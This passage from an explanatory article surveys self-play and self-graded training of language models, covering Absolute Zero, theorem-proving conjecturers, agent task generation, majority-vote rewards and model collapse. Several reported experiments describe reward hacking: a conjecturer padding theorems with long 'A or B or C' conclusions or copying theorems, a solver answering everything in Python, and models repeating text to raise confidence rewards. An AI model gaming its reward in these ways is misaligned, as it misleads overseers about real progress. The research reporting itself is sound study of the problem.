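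A Go program trained in a league with dedicated exploiters would help separate these explanations. If it resisted new attackers, the narrow range of opponents in ordinary self-play would look like the main problem. Both teams recommend trying methods of this kind, including one that approximates an equilibrium and has already worked in the board game Stratego. But populations of players take more compute to train, and training against an exploiter can only correct the weaknesses that the exploiter finds.

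KataGo trained to win at Go, as its makers wanted, and it lost because it misjudged an unusual position. A system can therefore have the right goal, perform far above human level on average, and still fail badly when someone pushes it into a situation its training covered poorly.

### What games have that most work lacks

Chess and Go have complete rules, so a program can work out exactly what position each move leads to. This lets it look ahead reliably and practise millions of times without acting in the real world. StarCraft is too complicated for AlphaStar to search in this way, but DeepMind could still run 16,000 matches at once for each learner. There is no comparable simulator for running a school or treating a patient. A simulator that only approximates the world its designers had in mind can also teach the wrong behaviour, as when agents playing hide-and-seek learned to exploit flaws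 in the simulated physics.

Games also have an exact score that takes almost no computation. To get such a score in Go, AlphaGo Zero trained under computer rules that always produce one, because under the rules people normally use, the score isn't well defined if play stops before the players have settled who controls which areas of the board. Outside games, exact scores are often available only for part of the job. A program that draws up a hospital's staff rota can quickly count unfilled shifts, but finding out whether the rota exhausts the nurses takes months.

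In a game, the score measures the whole goal. A Go program that wins by half a point has done everything its makers asked, however strange its moves. But a program that schedules staff could fill every shift and still produce a terrible rota, with the same person working every night. The training signal would reflect this only if someone had thought to include it. More self-play would make the program better at filling shifts, but would not make the training signal any more likely to include the missing part of the goal.

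## Experiments in which a program checks the answers

Code and formal mathematics are the closest language models come to playing a game, because Python or Lean can usually check an answer quickly and persuasive wording cannot get a wrong answer accepted. Unlike a game, though, neither supplies a starting position or an opponent, so in self-play a model has to keep writing new tasks.

### How Absolute Zero trains

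The puzzle about dropping repeats and adding up what remains belongs to one of three types that Zhao and colleagues used. All three start from a program, an input and the output that the program returns. Each type hides something different from the solver:

- *Deduction:* the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- *Abduction:* the solver sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that produces it. For an output of 8, the list 3, 3, 5 works, but so does a list containing only 8. Python therefore runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs.
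- *Induction:* the solver sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python also tests this program on pairs that the solver hasn't seen, so a program that merely lists the examples fails.

A single model both proposes and solves the puzzles. When it proposes, its prompt includes some of its earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different. It then makes several attempts at each puzzle that passes the data gate. The proposer's reward is again $1-s$, where $s$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed, or zero if all or none of them succeed.

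With eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0 for a puzzle that the solver never gets right, 0.75 for one that it gets right twice, and 0 for one that it always gets right. The reward is highest for a puzzle solved exactly once, but aiming for that is risky, because a solver that succeeds one time in eight on average will fail all eight attempts about a third of the time. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the average reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$. This is highest when $p$ is about 0.26, so the rule gives the proposer the most reward, on average, for puzzles that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

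Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on human-written benchmarks, three in programming and six in maths:

| Starting model | Code score | Maths score | Gain in the average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
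| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

Larger models gained more, at least within the Qwen family. The maths gains are surprising because the training puzzles were all about code. The 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 15.2 points in maths, and a general-purpose model of the same size gained 10.9. Zhao and colleagues report that six models other teams had trained on human-written programming problems gained only 0.65 points in maths on average.

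That comparison is a little unfair. Four of the six started from an instruction-trained version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in maths, so they had less room to improve. The two that started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero's gain of 15.2 points is still much larger, but it took the coding model to 39.1, only about two points above the instruction-trained version. Some of the gain may therefore come from bringing out mathematical ability that the model already had. Training on human maths problems also still produced better results in maths, with the best model trained that way scoring 45.8.

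### Whether the proposer has to learn

Absolute Zero's proposer is supposed to get better at choosing puzzles as the solver improves. To see how much this matters, Zhao and colleagues trained a version in which the model still wrote its own puzzles but earned rewards only for solving them. Its average score was just 1.4 points lower. Hiding the earlier puzzles from the proposer lowered the score more, by 3 points overall and about 5 in maths, possibly because the new puzzles became less varied.

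*CompassPlay* repeated the comparison on somewhat different benchmarks, averaging three runs of Absolute Zero. On coding, the starting model scored 46.6, a single run that trained only the solver scored 55.0, and Absolute Zero scored 56.9. On maths, the scores were 40.5, 48.0 and 47.7. Teaching the model to write better puzzles therefore added very little to the gain from practising on self-written ones.

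One possible reason is that a puzzle's difficulty is a poor measure of how much the solver learns from it. Two puzzles that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earn the same reward, even if one teaches a general technique and the other is tedious. Adjusting the target difficulty doesn't fix this. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) changed the reward to favour puzzles that the solver gets right half the time, and final accuracy fell by 2%.

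CompassPlay instead rewards puzzles for pushing the model's parameters in a similar direction to a set of reference problems. It calculates this direction, called the gradient, for training on the puzzle and for training on the reference problems, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two. A cosine near 1 means that a small training step on the puzzle should also help with the reference problems, and a cosine of 0 means that it should make almost no difference to them. With 32 human-written maths problems as the reference, this beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on maths, though the maths result is less certain because it varied by almost 3 points between runs. The improvement depended on human-written problems and solutions, though only a few.

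### Proposers that write theorems

Lean makes the proposer's job easier because it can check a proof of any statement written in its language. A proposer that writes puzzles outside mathematics may also have to supply a way to check the answers.

According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, DeepMind's olympiad prover AlphaProof keeps training while it tries to solve a particular problem. It practises on related problems that a fixed version of the language model Gemini writes for it, so only the prover improves.

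In 2025 Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), which trains both a *conjecturer* and a prover. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes the method. The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related theorem. It is trained to write theorems that the prover can only just prove. The prover attempts these along with the original training theorems, and learns by *expert iteration*. As *Bourbaki* (2025) explains, this means that the prover makes many attempts, trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, and tries again.

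Lean prevents the prover from learning false proofs, but it doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and training can become unstable as its data keeps changing. Dong and Ma also had to filter out artificially complicated conjectures. Chen and Li note that the conjectures of Minimo, an earlier system that learned mathematics from scratch, similarly became longer without becoming deeper.

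### Two hundred rounds with a guide

Luke Bailey and colleagues at Stanford, who wrote *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, suspected that these problems were the reason self-play tends to stop helping in long runs. Their experiment used 3,323 Lean problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, and ran for 200 rounds. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained heavily on Lean, took different roles:

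1. For each problem that the solver hadn't yet solved, the conjecturer wrote a simpler, related one.
2. The solver made eight attempts at every original problem and every new one, and Lean checked the proofs.
3. A *guide* scored each new problem for relevance to its target and for clarity.
4. The solver trained on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it solved at most half the time. The conjecturer trained on its own reward, and the guide stayed fixed.

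The conjecturer's reward was the difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score. The difficulty score was again $1-s$, but it was zero if the solver always failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30% in the round. The guide awarded up to five points for relevance, up to two for a simple conclusion and one for having no unnecessary assumptions. A very complicated conclusion, such as one that combined many unrelated clauses, scored zero overall. If the solver proved a new problem on two of its eight attempts, and the guide gave it four points for relevance, one for simplicity and one for its assumptions, the reward would be $0.75 \times 6 = 4.5$.

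Bailey and colleagues compared this with plain reinforcement learning on the same 3,323 problems, after testing three versions and choosing the best. To estimate where each method would level off, they fitted the curve

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_C$ is the share of problems solved at least once after the model has generated $C$ answers, $R_0$ is the starting share, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the value of $C$ at which half the eventual improvement has happened, and $B$ controls how sharply the curve rises. $A$ is the ceiling, the share the method would approach with unlimited computation. The guided method's fitted ceiling was 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues report as 7% higher than plain reinforcement learning's. In fewer than 80 rounds, the guided method passed the level at which they expected plain reinforcement learning to stop improving.

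By the end of the run, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the larger model had only four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one had about 1,600, spread over 200 rounds of training on those same problems. The result is good evidence that a small model can make up for its size with enough practice on a fixed set of problems, but it doesn't show that the small model is better at proving new theorems.

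### What went wrong without the guide

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, over 80% of the conjecturer's problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the original problems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving any one alternative proves the whole statement, but a long list can still be hard to work through, so the problems had the intermediate difficulty that earned a reward. For one target about the sides of a triangle, the conjecturer with the guide wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is one of the cases needed to prove the target. Without the guide, it wrote a convoluted list of alternatives.

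The unguided conjecturer produced more problems that the solver could learn from, but the solver then proved fewer of the targets. This is reward hacking by the conjecturer, and it happened even though Lean checked every proof. Counting the problems of suitable difficulty would have made the worse run look better.

Still, the guide raised the fitted ceiling only from 65.5% to 67.1%, and the uncertainty in the fit was about 1.1 points. Showing the conjecturer an unsolved target mattered much more. When the conjecturer had neither a target nor a guide, self-play did no better than plain reinforcement learning. A conjecturer that saw the targets but never trained did better, though the solver gradually mastered the kinds of problems this conjecturer wrote and ran short of new ones.

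The solver's training method also mattered. With one popular method, the solver soon gave almost the same answer on every attempt, so it solved each problem either always or never. The conjecturer then earned no reward and stopped learning, and the system did no better than the same method without self-play. Chae and colleagues also saw the variety of answers fall during Absolute Zero's training.

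People now checked the tasks instead of the proofs. Before the main experiment, Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the conjectures for flaws, and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them. This was possible because the flaws were easy to see. The researchers expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what counts as a useful stepping stone will change as the solver improves. A guide that learns could adapt, but its scores would need some other check.

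CompassPlay reports a different way for a conjecturer to cheat on the same 3,323 problems. Its conjecturer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and earned reward for new theorems whose proofs would push the solver's parameters in the same direction as the original proof. Copying the theorem was the easiest way to earn this reward, and after 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies of the theorems they came from, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed brought the share of near-copies below 0.5%. The corrected method then matched a difficulty-based reward with 40% less computing time, though after the full 150 rounds it had solved only 21 more problems (2,031 against 2,010), in one run of each.

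### A graph of theorems

These experiments leave open whether a prover and a conjecturer could keep finding new theorems indefinitely. Chen and Li give conditions under which they could. They represent theorems as points in an infinite network, and link two theorems only if any prover of a given type would have similar success with both. Training then works like this:

1. The prover trains on theorems with known proofs.
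2. The conjecturer moves from each of these theorems to a randomly chosen neighbour.
3. The prover attempts the neighbours. Because linked theorems are similar in difficulty, it can prove most of them within a reasonable number of attempts.
4. The newly proved theorems become the next training set.

The number of provable theorems grows exponentially if the network is well connected. In the simplest case, this means that for any finite group of theorems, the number of links leading out of the group is at least $1/\kappa$ of the total number of links its members have, for some fixed $\kappa$. If the prover fails to learn at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of each training set, the guaranteed number of provable theorems is multiplied in each round by

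$$\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^2.$$

With $\kappa = 2$ and $\epsilon = 5\%$, the factor is about 1.18, or 18% growth per round. If $\epsilon$ rises to 15%, the factor falls below 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees growth.

The theorem shows clearly what self-play needs in this setting, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions, particularly that there is always a next theorem that is only slightly harder and that the conjecturer can find it. In some parts of mathematics, the next interesting theorem may need an idea that the prover can't learn from any of its provable neighbours. Chen and Li's example of a network also shows how connectivity can fail. Each problem in it asks for an unknown exponent and is linked to the problems whose exponents are one higher and one lower. A block of 1,000 neighbouring problems has only two links leading out, so the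 conjecturer would spend nearly all its time on problems that the prover has already seen.

Growth in the number of theorems can also be worthless, as Chen and Li acknowledge, because a prover could learn endless variations on the same arithmetic. They suggest counting every theorem within a few steps of one that the prover knows. If two provers each know six theorems, the one whose theorems are divided between two clusters has more new theorems within reach than the one whose theorems are all in the same cluster. They also propose a conjecturer that chooses nearby theorems to increase this count. It might be less prone to the drift towards a few topics that affected STP, since near-duplicates would add little to the count.

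### Agents and software

Outside maths and puzzles, the proposer often has to supply both the task and a way to check the answer. Bailey and colleagues suggest that in software, the proposer could write a problem together with unit tests. The solver's grade would then be only as reliable as those tests. Some systems reduce this risk by basing their tasks on real material. Bailey and colleagues list one by Choi and co-authors that does this for code repair.

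Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, found another way to get a reliable check for *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Their proposer explores a simulated environment, chooses a task and carries it out, which shows that the task is possible. It saves the state of the environment at the end and at useful points along the way. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only a description of the task. A program then compares what the solver changed with what the proposer changed.

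The saved intermediate states also help the solver learn from failure. If it completes two of four subtasks, it gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 0. Without partial credit, the solver learns nothing from a group of $G$ attempts if they all fail or all succeed, which happens with probability $(1-p)^G + p^G$ when each succeeds with probability $p$. For a task that the solver completes 5% of the time, it would learn nothing from a group of eight attempts about two thirds of the time.

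Liu and colleagues tested this in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for jobs such as payments and to-do lists, and in two text-based worlds, one set in a household and the other involving science experiments. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed:

| Training | AppWorld (30-billion-parameter model) | Household (4 billion) | Science (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
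| None | 25.15 | 17.14 | 7.03 |
| Self-play | 59.67 | 85.07 | 42.92 |
| Human-written tasks | 62.65 | 95.71 | 49.63 |
| Self-play, then human-written tasks | 69.20 | 98.57 | 63.26 |

In AppWorld, self-play came within about 3 points of training on human-written tasks, a gap no larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. Self-play could save a lot of work, since AppWorld's creators spent five months generating its data. The gaps in the other two environments were wider. Self-play followed by training on human-written tasks worked best in all three environments, although some of that advantage may come from more training.

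Scores depended heavily on how the proposer found its tasks. When it wrote them without exploring, and the solver's most common result served as the answer, the AppWorld score was 29.46. The same method scored 4.80 in the science environment, below the untrained model. Exploration raised the AppWorld score to 45.83, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.67.

However, the check only tests whether the solver reached the same state as the proposer, not whether that state matches the description. A filter ensures that every app or object in the description appeared while the proposer was working, but a vague or slightly wrong description could still pass. Liu and colleagues also warn that the check can't determine whether a task is safe or appropriate.

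### Starting from random settings

Apart from Minimo, the models in these experiments were trained on a lot of human text before self-play, but *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts two small networks, a generator and a learner, from random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language. These programs output sequences of bytes, and the learner trains to predict each byte from the ones before it.

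Their first idea was to reward the generator for sequences that the learner found hard to predict. But a program can make a sequence arbitrarily hard to predict by adding random bytes, which contain nothing to learn. So they switched to a reward based on the direction in which the learner's parameters had moved over the second half of training so far. A sequence earns a high reward if training on it would push the parameters strongly in that direction. Random bytes push them in unrelated directions, and sequences that the learner has already mastered barely push them at all.

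The learner's predictions of real text, images, speech, melodies and DNA improved steadily with the amount of computation, although it had never trained on any of this data. The error fitted a power law, $L(C) = E + AC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation and $E$ is the error that remains however much computation is used. Progress was much slower when the learner trained on randomly chosen programs. The generator had found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas Cowsik and colleagues found none among 164 million random programs. Given enough examples, the learner could also reverse strings almost perfectly without further training.

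Some of what the learner picks up carries over to real data. Cowsik and colleagues think this is because it learns general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, that appear in many kinds of data. The training can't teach it facts about the world, such as the capital of France, because those have to come from real data. The models were tiny, with under 25 million parameters, and Cowsik and colleagues used samples of real text and DNA to choose the training settings. Training on artificial grammars that people had designed worked better for text and code.

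### Whether the model learns anything new

A model's score can rise without the model becoming able to solve anything new, because training may simply make it more reliable at problems that it could already solve occasionally. Researchers look for this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

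$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves one 60% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After training, it always solves the first and never the second. Its average pass@1 rises from about 30% to 50%, while its average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%. A comparison based on single attempts would show only the improvement.

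Chae and colleagues made this comparison for Absolute Zero's 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them when $k$ was large. The difference at large $k$ wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that self-play destroyed any abilities. The results also give no sign of new abilities, which supports the view that training mostly made existing ability more reliable.

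Chae and colleagues explain the result with an argument that Wu and co-authors called the "invisible leash" in 2025. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so if the base model gives a solution zero probability, that solution never earns a reward. Absolute Zero applies the same kind of training to puzzles that a proposer chooses, so Chae and colleagues conclude that it can't reach solutions outside the base model's range either.

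This limit is weak if taken literally, because a language model normally gives every possible string of text at least some tiny probability. The practical worry is about solutions so rare that nobody would ever see one. Self-play can get round this by having the model practise on easier problems, which training on a fixed set of hard problems doesn't allow. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It would find the whole proof about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 50%, it will find the proof about once in a thousand attempts, even if it has never seen a correct proof of the theorem.

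Bailey and colleagues' long run provides some evidence that this happens. Plain reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of their problems in 4 million generated answers. The guided method solved nearly 10% of these in 8 million. As the solver got closer to proving a target, it also trained on more of the problems that the conjecturer had written for that target, as one would expect if those problems were stepping stones. Some of the 10% may be luck, because the 1,346 were the problems that one run had missed, and a second run of plain reinforcement learning would probably have solved a few. The guided run also had twice as many attempts. But it was ahead throughout training, and it beat repeated sampling from the original model without any training, which is close to a direct test of the leash.

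The two studies are compatible. Chae and colleagues tested finished models on outside benchmarks, after training in which the proposer had no particular problem to work towards. Bailey and colleagues counted every problem that the solver proved at any point in 200 rounds, and aimed their new problems at specific targets. When they removed the targets and the guide, the advantage over plain reinforcement learning disappeared. Self-play therefore seems able to extend what a model can do in practice, but only when something directs the training, which in Bailey and colleagues' experiments was a list of problems that people had chosen.

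Those problems came mostly from existing collections of school, competition and undergraduate maths, so this run doesn't show self-play going beyond human ability, though AI systems did produce computer-checked proofs of new results in 2026. The run also doesn't show how much of what the solver learned would help with other theorems. A good test would use theorems that played no part in training and give the original model as many attempts at them as the whole self-play run used. If the trained model still proved theorems that the original model didn't, it would have gained a more general ability to prove theorems.

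## Experiments in which models grade themselves

Python and Lean can check code and formal proofs, but for most questions no program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Some researchers therefore take the reward from the model itself. A model can earn reward for giving its most common answer, for being confident, or for work it rates highly when acting as a judge. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first two kinds of reward *intrinsic*. They depend on what the model already believes, so training could make a model more certain without making it more accurate.

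### Voting on the answers

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a test's questions without the answers, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The model answered each question 64 times, and its most common answer became the label. The training update then used half of those attempts, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems for school students, a 7-billion-parameter maths model's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On a test of graduate-level science, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

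The model learned only from its own votes, yet it became more accurate than its first majority vote. On one maths test, a single answer from a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model was right more than 20 percentage points more often than the untrained model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues explain that the votes improve during training, so later labels are better than earlier ones. On another test, training on votes came close to matching the results of training on the correct answers.

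They also suggest that wrong votes do so little damage because most attempts still get the correct reward. Early in training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards matched what the true answer would have given. Suppose the right answer is 17, and of 64 attempts, 10 say 12, 4 say 17 and the other 50 give various other wrong answers. The vote picks 12, but those 50 attempts still correctly get a reward of 0, so 78% of the rewards are correct.

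This explanation is weaker than it looks, because training on that question still reinforces 12 and discourages 17. A grader that scored every answer 0 would be right 94% of the time and teach the model nothing. The useful learning probably comes from questions where the vote is right, and then carries over to other questions. That would fit another of Zuo and colleagues' results. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on problems of different difficulty, it gained 45 points on the easiest group and 17 on the hardest.

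Asking the model more times solves only part of the problem. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of error. A small sample can produce the wrong majority by chance, and the model can also be biased, so that its most common answer is wrong however many times it is asked. They conclude that there is no general way to identify this bias without outside supervision. Their method therefore addresses only chance errors, by making more cautious updates when a vote looks unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest existing voting method in 24 of 30 settings.

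### Confidence and self-written scores

A confidence reward can be computed from a single answer. The simplest version multiplies together the probabilities the model gave each token it wrote. If every token had a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer would earn 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on this reward made answers too short. Other versions reward low average uncertainty per token. Models learned to raise that reward by repeating themselves, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting failed more slowly, as did self-certainty, which compares the model's predictions with a uniform guess over all tokens.

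A model can also grade itself in words. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) introduced a version of this in which a model generates its own rewards and trains to increase them. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu et al., 2025) combined self-written scores with an outside reward model. A single 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote instructions as the Challenger and carried them out as the Solver. The Solver received the reward model's score and the Challenger received the negative of the Solver's average, so the Challenger was rewarded for writing requests that the Solver handled badly.

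In some runs this degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not they had anything to do with programming. Kuba and colleagues then had a frozen copy of the starting model score each exchange out of seven, with points for a clear instruction and a useful response, for example. Both players received this score as well, which gave the Challenger a reason to write sensible requests. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. (The requests were still odd. After 1,000 rounds, the Challenger asked for instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank.)

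Kuba and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each trained model with the starting model. The self-play model won 40.6% of comparisons, and a model trained on existing instructions won 40.9%. The starting model would win about a third of comparisons against itself, because they count ties separately. Self-play after ordinary training raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, but without the score the model gives itself, the win rate fell to 40.0%. Most of the improvement was in open-ended conversation, and results on one collection of typical chatbot requests got worse. The training is "data-free" in the sense that it needs no supply of instructions. An outside reward model still did much of the grading, and Kuba and colleagues accept that its quality limits how good the trained model can become.

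### When the model also writes the questions

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside reward model and had the system write its own questions. They start with two copies of a language model. The Challenger earns the most for questions on which the Solver agrees with itself about half the time, and the Solver trains on its own majority votes. The *R-Zero* project page gives these averages over maths and general reasoning tests:

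| Model | Start | Practice with an untrained Challenger | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 27.10 | 30.83 | 34.27 | 34.92 | 34.64 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 34.49 | 36.43 | 37.93 | 38.45 | 38.73 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the smaller model got slightly worse in the third. Training the Challenger seems to have mattered more than training the proposer did in Absolute Zero. But the majority labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, their accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, measured against the answers of a much stronger language model. The Challenger's reward makes this decline hard to avoid, because it favours questions on which the Solver's votes are split. Absolute Zero doesn't have this problem, because Python supplies its answers.

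Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays or advice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use hints instead. A proposer writes a question $q$ and a hint $h$, and a generator answers the question without seeing the hint. The proposer's reward is based on how much less likely the generator would have been to write that answer, $a$, if it had seen the hint:

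$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\big].$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\pi$ gives the generator's probability for each token. If the hint lowers every token's probability from 50% to 40%, $\delta$ is about 0.22. The generator then answers again with the hint, and trains to prefer that answer to the one it wrote without the hint.

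The weakness is that $\delta$ measures change, not improvement. A hint to answer in French would make an English answer very unlikely without making the French answer any better. Huang and colleagues discard the half of the pairs with the largest $\delta$, partly because big changes make training unstable. They also prove a guarantee for an idealised version of the method, but this is useful only if the answer written with the hint is usually better, which a grader would normally have to establish.

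After two rounds, the average over seven measures of conversation, instruction-following and maths rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for a Qwen model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model. These gains are small, but R-Zero lowered the average for both models. R-Zero raised the Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 10.42% to 14.92%, but lowered its score on the strictest measure of instruction-following from 43.07% to 37.56%, the kind of loss that maths scores alone would not show.

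### Why voting makes a model more certain

He and colleagues explain mathematically what majority voting does to a single question:

1. The majority answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0.
2. Training tries to increase the reward, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ discourages large changes to the model.
3. The best compromise multiplies the probability of every response that gives the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. All the probabilities then shrink by the same factor, so that they add up to 1 again.
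4. The majority answer is now more common, so it wins the next vote too, and the process repeats.

If the majority answer has probability $p$, one complete update changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

For example, suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers 10% of the time. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 3, this happens:

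| Complete updates | Popular wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 93.1% | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.99 while accuracy falls from 30% to under 1%. If the popular answer had been right, accuracy would have risen from 60% to 99% in the same calculation. He and colleagues call this *sharpening* and show that confidence rewards have a similar effect. Real training moves only part of the way towards each complete update, so it takes more steps. The theorem also assumes that the same answer keeps winning the vote and that its probability keeps rising. He and colleagues found that both assumptions held in their tests.

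Sharpening also makes mistakes harder to undo. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes how repeated selection narrows the set of answers that can be rewarded later. In the example, a batch of 64 attempts almost certainly contains the right answer at the start, but after four updates only about a third of batches would.

To see whether this happens in practice, He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training just strengthened the model's initial preference, whether that was right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong.

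More surprisingly, when they trained the model on single problems that it kept getting wrong, it learned to solve two other problems that it had previously failed. Sharpening on one question can therefore help with another, if the model's confidence on the other question is a good guide to the right answer. This may be how the models in *TTRL* became more accurate than their first majority vote. The theorem describes each training question alone and doesn't cover how training on one affects the others.

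### Rise and fall

He and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority voting worked at least as well as training on the true answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy on outside tests fell. They tuned five intrinsic rewards, and performance eventually got worse under almost every setting. Even the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

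How soon collapse happens depends mostly on the base model. If its confident answers are usually right, sharpening mostly strengthens good answers, and the bad ones take longer to dominate. He and colleagues compared seven models using settings that speed up collapse. Three collapsed within 22 steps, while the other four lasted between 112 and 195. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest using a short self-graded run to choose a base model, since it took less than a fifth as much computation as training all seven properly. They say this needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, which can't be measured without one.

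Small training sets are an exception. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for all 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. Training on the 40 questions of a maths competition was also stable and improved scores on a different competition. In the most extreme test, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became confident in the wrong answers, yet its scores on outside tests still went up. They suspect that it memorised a few answers without otherwise changing much. Self-grading is therefore fairly safe for adapting a model to a short list of questions, but it can't replace large-scale training on checked answers because it is stable only on small sets.

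Some self-improving systems haven't collapsed in the runs their developers report. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that handle both images and text, without outside data. An 8-billion-parameter version went from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual maths in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising when training stopped after five. Five rounds may be too few for a collapse to appear, since the runs He and colleagues studied also seemed to go well at first.

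### Filtering the tasks

*Survive or Collapse*, by Sophia Xiao Pu and colleagues, argues that researchers have focused too much on the reward and that the data gate, the filter that decides which self-made tasks enter training, matters more. In the experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model played two roles: a proposer that wrote Python programs and a solver that predicted what they would print. The solver was rewarded either for matching Python's actual output or for agreement among its 16 answers. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, judged against either Python's output or the proposer's own prediction.

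When the gate was on, it admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. When it was off, it admitted anything in a readable format. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operations on whole numbers, in which a program can never have two different outputs. The table gives the accuracy of the seven combinations they tried:

| Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Gate | Python | Tiny language |
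|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | | | *0.14* | *0.53* |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

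Every combination learned when the gate was on, and a solver trained on agreement did almost as well as one trained on true outputs. Every Python run ended near zero when the gate was off.

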